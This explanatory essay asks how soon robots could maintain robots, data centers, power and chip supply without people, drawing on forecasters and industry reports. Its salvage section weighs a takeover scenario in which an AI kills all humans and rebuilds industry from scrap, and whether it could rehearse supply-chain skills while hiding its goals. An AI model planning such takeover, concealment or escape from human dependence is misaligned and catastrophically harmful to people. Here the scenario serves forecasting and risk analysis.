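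The amount of material is less of a problem. A humanoid uses only about a tenth of the materials in a car, according to *How quickly could robots scale up?* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI. Final assembly wouldn't take many workers either. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, so 500,000 a year would take about 2,000 to 6,000. These figures exclude the workers who make the components or mine the materials.

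Companies may be slow to automate some of those jobs because, as Clara Collier points out in her Asterisk interview with Cotra and Lee, they may have less incentive to automate the many minor inputs than chip production. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on such work without special training for each product. If she is right, a fleet could learn to run a seal or grease factory even if nobody had automated it before. It would still take time. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

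### Could a few robots live on salvage?

Some people who debate AI takeover argue that AI could manage without most of this industry at first. In their scenario, everyone dies at once, leaving a very capable AI on a chip with its own solar panel and two robots to control. Every extra chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI. The robots repair each other and build more robots from scrap until there are enough of them to make new chips. Critics reply that the robots would wear out long before then.

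Power is probably the smallest problem. The grid would soon fail without its operators, but solar panels can work without it, and rooftop panels are built to last 25 to 30 years. Many home systems switch off when the grid goes down, so the robots might have to rewire them. As a rough illustration, suppose a panel supplies 2 kilowatt-hours a day, a robot uses 8, and an AI chip with its cooling uses 24. One hundred robots and 1,000 chips would then need about 12,400 panels, plus batteries for the night.

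How long the chips would last is less clear. Supporters of the argument expect decades if the AI keeps them clean and cool, while AI Impacts gives five to seven years. Both could be right, since data centers use their chips heavily. The size of the fleet would also depend on how many chips each robot needs. Even a large data center could run only a small fleet if controlling each robot took thousands of chips, but chips would hardly limit the fleet if each robot's onboard computer could handle most of the control.

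Two robots are too few to keep each other running. By the earlier calculation, if each failed once a week, both would be broken at once after 69 days on average, even with ten-hour repairs. Eight robots would almost never all fail together by chance. Factories build thousands of robots a year, so eight would be easy to supply, but they would have to be able to repair each other. A large supply of identical robots to take parts from would make this easier, because the fleet could swap whole joints for years before it had to rebuild one.

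Critics also expect robots built from scrap to lose reliability and finesse with each generation. Suppose a robot can build four others before it wears out, and each generation works 20 percent more slowly and wears out 20 percent sooner than the one before. A robot in the next generation could build about 2.6 others. By the fourth generation after the original, each could build only about 0.7, too few to replace itself.

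But the losses need not add up. If every generation uses factory-made motors and gears, its parts are no worse than the last generation's, and the best robots can do the most delicate assembly. The problem is more serious once the robots make their own parts. Even then, crude tools can produce accurate ones. For example, machinists can make very flat surfaces by rubbing three metal plates against one another in turn, without a flat plate to copy.

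The size of the fleet matters more. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week. If each breakdown used up one actuator, the fleet would need 52,000 a year, and the 480,000 in the donor example would last about nine years. But Lee thinks sustaining a modern civilization would take tens of millions of bodies, partly because the work is spread across so many places. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. If 10 million robots each needed a new reducer every week, they would use 520 million a year, about 30 times current world output.

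Salvage could therefore keep a small group of robots and AIs going, but not today's economy. The argument depends on whether the small group could grow into an industry before its supplies ran out. That industry could do without food, clothing and most consumer goods, but it would still need mines, steel and chemicals. Nobody has worked out in detail how many robots the smallest such industry would require.

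AI Impacts also objects that an AI can't be sure of skills it has never tested. If it killed everyone before showing it could run its whole supply chain, it would be risking its own future. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't remove this risk, because people have such hands and still find supply-chain jobs hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts argues that humans would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals.

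Part of this objection weakens if the AI has plenty of spares. A reply to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the AI Impacts essay as posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the AI might have enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and expand that industry. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.) It would then need only a few skills at the start, such as swapping modules and wiring solar panels. Much of the testing could also happen openly and with companies' help, because they have good commercial reasons to let AI run factories and repair machines.

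How long the spares would last depends on which parts the fleet can do without. Batteries age even when unused, and the longest test by Lam and colleagues covers less than 14 years, but the fleet could reduce its need for them. A robot in a workshop can run on a cable, and an AI without deadlines could work only in daylight. Wheeled robots could also carry lead-acid batteries, which are heavy but much easier to make. Chips may be a tighter limit because they have no such simple substitute, so a fleet that can work slowly might run short of control computers long before its joints stop working.

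## Does robot self-maintenance come before or after autonomous data centers, power and chip supply?

The order depends on the level of upkeep. Robots already charge themselves, and they will probably learn to swap one another's modules at about the same time as they learn to maintain a server hall. Bench repair looks further off, and building whole robots without people would also require chips made without people. Even once robots can do the repairs, companies may keep paying technicians to do them for years.

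### When can robots start, and how long can they last?

Asking which stage comes first can mean asking when robots will first do a job, such as running a data center, without human help, or how long they could keep doing it if nobody repaired them. A data center with plenty of spare robots could run without people before any robot had repaired another, but only until the spares ran out.

That time depends on how many failures robots can't fix:

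endurance in years = spare robots ÷ (failures per year × (1 − repair coverage))

Suppose a site always needs 50 working robots and has 150 more in storage. If each robot fails once every 1,000 hours on average, 50 robots running around the clock fail 438 times a year.

| Repair coverage | Robots lost per year | Time until the spares run out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 438 | 125 days |
| 50% | 219 | 8 months |
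| 90% | 44 | 3.4 years |
| 99% | 4.4 | 34 years |

These times don't account for aging in storage, which would ruin many batteries and seals well before 34 years were up. They also hold only if the robots always have the parts they need. At 99 percent coverage, the fleet would make nearly 15,000 repairs in 34 years. If each repair used one actuator, the 150 spare robots, with 30 actuators each, could supply only 4,500, which would last about ten years at 438 a year. To reach 34 years, the fleet would have to rebuild worn actuators or get new ones from a factory.

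Buying spare robots is an alternative to learning repair. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*, a Russian article from June 2026, describes an American company's plan to buy 143 humanoids from AgiBot for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The first 30 are to train alongside people at the company's Michigan data center. At that price, 150 spares would cost about $14 million. Lasting ten years with no repairs would take 4,380 spares and cost about $410 million, compared with the billions that a large AI data center costs.

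### Would robot upkeep have to come first?

If robots wear out within months and nobody can repair them, every stage that relies on them can last only months. A data center that relied on the robots in the example would be autonomous for only 125 days. This is the main reason to think that robot upkeep must come first.

How soon the data center would stop also depends on how long its equipment can run without repair. Turyshev assumes that 12 percent of the computing modules in his orbital data center fail each year. At that rate, half would still work after nearly six years. That estimate is optimistic, because one failed pump or power converter can stop many modules. Even so, a server hall might outlast its robots by years. Power equipment may tolerate failures less well, because when a turbine's bearing fails, the whole turbine stops and the AI loses that power at once.

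A fleet could also make its reserve last longer by doing less work. Planned replacement, much of it to install newer hardware, takes about 420 of the 560 to 700 robot-hours that Turyshev allows per megawatt each year. Unplanned repairs take 87 to 172 hours, and inspection and other support work takes 50 to 100. Without planned replacement, the robots would do 25% to 40% as much work. If idle robots didn't fail, the 125-day reserve would then last ten to seventeen months. But the fleet couldn't put off all planned replacement for long, because batteries and pumps wear out.

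Maintaining the robots would add little to the total. Turyshev allows for 1.2 major robot failures per megawatt each year, out of about 70 unplanned repairs. That is one failure for every 470 to 580 hours of robot work, a more cautious assumption than the example above. He expects each robot repair to take 8 to 20 hours, as long as replacing a radiator panel and longer than any other job on his list. Robot failures therefore account for less than 2 percent of the unplanned repairs but 11 to 14 percent of the time spent on them. All these failure rates are design assumptions.

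Turyshev plans for broken robots. Winches and tow points let other machines move a robot that has lost power. Fixed arms with overlapping reach can then replace its joints, cameras or cables, and mobile robots can bring parts to a fixed arm that has failed. If these repairs don't work, a spare robot takes over. The next fallback is a visiting spacecraft that can replace all the robots on site, and people come only as a last resort. He notes that past missions have not demonstrated the repair of a disabled maintenance robot.

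### Could it arrive together with data-center upkeep?

Swapping a robot's forearm takes many of the same skills as swapping a part in a server. In both jobs, a robot has to find the right unit, grip it without disturbing anything nearby, release it, line up the replacement and check that it works. A robot that can do one job shouldn't need to learn much more to do the other.

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of the data-center side. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe four stages of automation beyond purely manual work, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

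- Level 1: technicians use robotic devices as tools.
- Level 2: robots do specialized tasks while people supervise them or steer them remotely.
- Level 3: robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision.
- Level 4: robots do every repair in the data center without supervision.

The team was exploring robots between Levels 2 and 3. It found even the first two levels challenging but expected the rest to be easier once robots had reached Level 2. At Level 4, designers could stop leaving room for people and pack the equipment more densely.

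When a network link fails, technicians try the simplest repair first and move to the next only if the fault remains or returns:

1. Pull out the transceiver, wait a few seconds and push it back in.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber.
3. Replace the transceiver and, if necessary, the cable.
4. Replace the network card or switch.

Microsoft's prototypes handled the first two steps. The cleaning robot could inspect eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and a full cleaning took a few minutes. The robots could eventually carry spare transceivers for the third step, but the team did not tackle laying new fiber through the crowded channels around the racks.

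Hong and colleagues found that the biggest difficulties were dense cabling and the variety of parts. Large data centers use dozens of transceiver designs, and the end a robot has to grip varies in shape, material and stiffness. The owner of a robot fleet could avoid much of this variety by choosing one model with one type of latch. Other parts of robot repair are harder than replacing a transceiver, which is light and sits in a fixed socket. A robot's arm is heavy, the robot may have fallen in an awkward place, and the joint needs calibration after the repair.

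Operators were still testing such robots in 2026. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta is trying robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB to swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment. According to TechRadar, one of Meta's simplest robots is a mechanical finger that presses power buttons, and a scissor lift with a robotic arm is on trial in Ohio. One Meta employee warned that robots could replace 80 percent of the technicians before long, but that is a worker's guess. Meta's two-armed robots work under human supervision, which puts them at about Level 2.

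Elsewhere, robots are mostly used for inspection. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* reports that NTT Data has put a wheeled robot with arms and a basic claw in 15 data centers, where it checks humidity and heat and does simple tasks. Several other operators have tested four-legged robots for surveillance and sensor readings. Microsoft Research still describes its robots as under development on its page *Future AI Infrastructure*, and plans for them to handle hardware from rack assembly to decommissioning.

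Better hardware can also reduce maintenance work. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Microsoft Puts 3M EBO Technology to Work. Can 3M Scale It?*, reports that Microsoft will use a new kind of fiber connector in its Azure data centers. The connector widens the beam of light before it crosses the joint, so a speck of dust blocks less of it. 3M, which makes the connectors, claims they need less cleaning and inspection, and the trade publication Capacity reports that they should also be faster to install. If the claims are right, Microsoft's cleaning robot will have less to do. Robot makers could similarly reduce upkeep with sealed joints and standard latches.

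These companies describe robots that work on servers and cables, not on other robots, so data-center upkeep is ahead of robot upkeep for now. Robot upkeep by module swaps could catch up quickly if an operator bought robots designed for it. Some people in debates about AI takeover suggest watching for a sealed data center whose machines repair everything inside, with only discarded electronics coming in. Those machines would have to repair each other as well as the data center, since they would be sealed in too.

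### Why might people keep the repair job longest?

Companies automate a job when it pays, and automating robot repair may not pay for a long time. If each of the 438 yearly repairs in the example takes a technician ten hours, the site needs about two full-time technicians. At $100,000 each, their combined yearly cost would be less than 5 percent of the price of the 50 robots. A company that already had technicians on site would save little by developing robots to replace them.

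Lee expects this pattern across much of industry. He argues that for most tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of the job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a person's work, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the system. He would leave some jobs to people, including fixing the robot when it breaks.

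In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones that help separate what AI can do from what companies use it for:

- Adequacy: if people stopped working in a sector, machines could still produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

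Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants behind AI. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research and could reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, which would make it possible to reach the same milestones in production.

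She also points out that adequacy may pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. Similarly, robots might be able to keep some of a fleet running, slowly and with many ruined parts, while every company still employed technicians. Companies would have a strong reason to let them go only when robots neared supremacy in repair.

For robots, adequacy must also specify how long the fleet has to keep working. A fleet that can't repair anything could still work for 125 days on its spares, so producing some output without people doesn't show that it can maintain itself.

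The savings from automation grow with the size of the fleet. Ten million humanoids with the same failure rate and repair time would need about 440,000 technicians, who might be hard to find. A Meta spokesperson quoted by TechRadar describes a major shortage of skilled workers during the current building boom. According to DatacenterDynamics, small data centers near their users often can't justify on-site staff, so robots may be useful there sooner.

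Operators might keep some human workers even where labor is very expensive. Turyshev considers when it would be worth sending people to an orbital data center, where each worker needs life support, radiation protection and a way home. In his cost cases, occasional visits make sense at tens of megawatts, and dedicated personnel at several hundred megawatts to a gigawatt. He presents these cases as tests of his assumptions, not forecasts, but they suggest that a few people could be worth their cost at large sites because they can diagnose unforeseen faults.

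The first autonomous data centers may therefore depend on human robot mechanics. If those mechanics disappeared, the robots would have only the parts already in stock, and companies stock enough to last until the next delivery, not for decades without one. Turyshev bases his inventory on deliveries every six months.

### How do power and chips compare?

Robots have an easier job in a data center than in most power systems, because a data center holds thousands of similar servers under one roof, on level floors. A power system may include turbines, transformers and fuel pipelines, with lines running across hundreds of kilometres. Lee argues that for scattered work, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect cables, a person has to be there for the last 1 percent of the job even if robots can do the other 99 percent. He doesn't discuss power equipment, but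 substations and power lines present the same difficulty.

Repair robots would have to travel to these places, carry parts, and work in mud and rain, where they would probably fail more often. A fleet spread across many sites would also have only a few robots at each, so chance breakdowns would disrupt each site more.

How hard it is to maintain a power supply without humans depends on the type of power. A solar field beside a data center has many identical panels and few moving parts. In Turyshev's solar-powered design, the panels, batteries, converters and distribution units account for 8 percent of unplanned repairs but about a fifth of the repair time. Solar power also needs no fuel deliveries, while a gas plant depends on wells and pipelines that need upkeep too. AI could therefore run solar power without human help soon after it could run data centers that way, or even at the same time.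 Running a whole grid would probably take longer.

Chip production needs more specialized knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details that aren't in the textbooks, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AIs to be better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error.

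This profit motive could lead companies to automate repairs in chip factories before robot repair. Cotra expects heavy pressure to expand production because AI companies already strain TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing the staff would speed up an existing factory much. If the main obstacle is expertise, AI could help without robots by telling less experienced workers what to do.

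Denain and Rivière note that precision reducers are less demanding to make than chips. A robot fleet could therefore probably learn to make them without people well before it could make chips.

But robots also need chips for their motor controllers, cameras and main computers. While people run the factories, chips are less of a constraint than gears, since current output of motion controllers would be enough for more than seven times as many humanoids as current output of gear reducers. Without people, a fleet that could make its own gears but not chips would depend on controllers that were stored or taken from other machines. Many motor controllers use older, simpler types of chip than AI servers do, so the fleet might be able to make chips for its joints before it could make chips for the AI.

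### Cotra and Lee on what holds robots back

Cotra and Lee both expect physical work to be one of the last obstacles to self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

Lee bases much of his case on repairability. About six years before the interview, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mix of thin profits, the human labor needed for upkeep, and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair.

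He sees the same gap in humanoids. A prototype might cost a million dollars and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all of a person's abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired ones. He says manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but repairability may not improve as predictably.

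He also argues that when Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take. That is a reason to doubt Microsoft's expectation that Level 4 will follow easily from Level 2. The last few percent also matter in the spares calculation, where raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent extends the reserve from 3.4 years to 34.

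Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If AI became good enough to make full use of today's robots, it would already have many to control, and factories would be making more every year. She believes in general-purpose robots because she expects physical tasks to follow a pattern similar to the one seen in software. Computers learned arithmetic and chess by specialized methods, but later learned coding, conversation and essay writing together through broad training.

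If Cotra is right, better AI would also weaken Lee's argument about repairs, because much of a mechanic's skill is finding the fault and choosing what to do next. Bearings would still wear out, but a fleet whose robots were good at both tasks could keep running despite frequent breakdowns.

Bench repair is a harder test of her view because it depends on touch. Her interviewer, Clara Collier, brings up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots may lack even the sensors needed to collect training data on how human hands feel things. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras. If Brooks is right, better AI alone might let robots swap modules but not rebuild a strain-wave gear.

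Lee accepts that robots with poor hands could still be useful. If the robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. He also accepts that AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI production still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. A similar measure for robot upkeep would be the number of technicians per thousand robots.

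They largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years:

| | Would suggest an earlier date | Would suggest a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Better robot hands, rising humanoid production, and robots taking over more steps in making AI | No progress in general-purpose robotics, or little new automation in chip and power production |
| Lee | Many more humanoids, with falling costs and easier repairs, even if their hands are mediocre | Rapid progress in robotics but very few humanoids |

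So far, the production numbers support Cotra's view. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, although from a tiny base and mostly for research or marketing. There is much less evidence on repairability.

Robots like today's may not be the only route to AI that runs without humans. Cotra thinks very capable AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee observes that human cells repair themselves and that no ordinary manufacturing process can match the way a cut finger heals. Such machines could make gearboxes and spare actuators unnecessary, but neither Cotra nor Lee offers a design, so it is impossible to estimate how much maintenance the machines would need.

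### A difficulty ranking made by language models

Yamakawa asked language models to rate the difficulty of his 21 self-sustaining technologies on a scale from 1, for problems researchers could solve within a few months to several years, to 5, for problems that might take over a century. The models rated each technology in four situations: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, and with no help, either on Earth or in space.

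He ran the exercise five times with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. In four runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and working alone in space was hardest. Self-replication, acquiring resources and developing ethics were among the hardest items. For AI alone on Earth, two of those runs gave a century or more for many of the technologies. The other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics.

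The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the order of the four situations. Most technologies were rated easiest for AI alone in space, typically at 2.5, or a few decades at most. Yamakawa suggests possible reasons, such as plentiful sunlight and freedom from human regulations. But the other Gemini run produced nearly the opposite order, so the reversal is stronger evidence that the method is unreliable than that these technologies would be easier in space.

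Agreement among the other four runs doesn't prove much either, because language models learn from overlapping text and can repeat the same common opinion without any evidence about how hard the engineering is. One version had no information from after September 2021. Yamakawa warns against putting much trust in the predictions, though he thinks they can be a starting point for further research.

Self-replication stayed near the top of the ranking in every run, which fits the view that making new hardware is harder than repairing it. But the ranking has no separate rating for robots that repair robots, so it can't show whether they will come before autonomous power or chip supply.

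### An order for each level of upkeep

| Level | Likely order | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charging and inspection | Before all three stages | Little, since robots already do both |
| 2. Calibration and lubrication | Before or together with data-center upkeep | Trouble with oil changes, which have had little testing |
| 3. Module swap | Together with data-center upkeep, and before the upkeep of a whole grid | Robot makers' choice of connectors, and how reliably robots can insert modules |
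| 4. Bench repair | After routine data-center upkeep, at about the same time as heavy power repairs, and before a full chip supply | Better touch, and practice on worn parts |
| 5. Making the parts | Gears and bearings before chips; complete robots together with chips or later | Large stocks of controllers |

This is an order of ability. In business, people may keep doing jobs at levels 3 and 4 after robots have learned them.

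Bench repair comes at about the same stage as heavy repairs at power plants. A plant can't keep a spare for every large machine, so someone has to open a turbine or pump and replace the worn parts inside. A robot that could do this would have many of the skills needed to rebuild an actuator, though the parts would be much bigger. Robots in a server hall can instead replace whole units for years, while stocks last. Chip production comes later than bench repair because chip factories also contain pumps, bearings and robot arms that need rebuilding.

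Each level also changes how long the 50 robots in the example could last. With levels 1 and 2 alone, they would use up their spares in 125 days, or somewhat later if better care prevented some failures. With module swaps, the actuators in the spare robots could keep them going for about ten years. Bench repair would extend this until the fleet ran out of bearings, seals, battery cells or control boards, after which it would need factories.

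Module swaps could come earlier at nuclear waste sites and in orbit, where owners have a reason to pay for robots that repair one another from the start. Owners of ordinary data centers have no such reason as long as a technician can drive there the same day.
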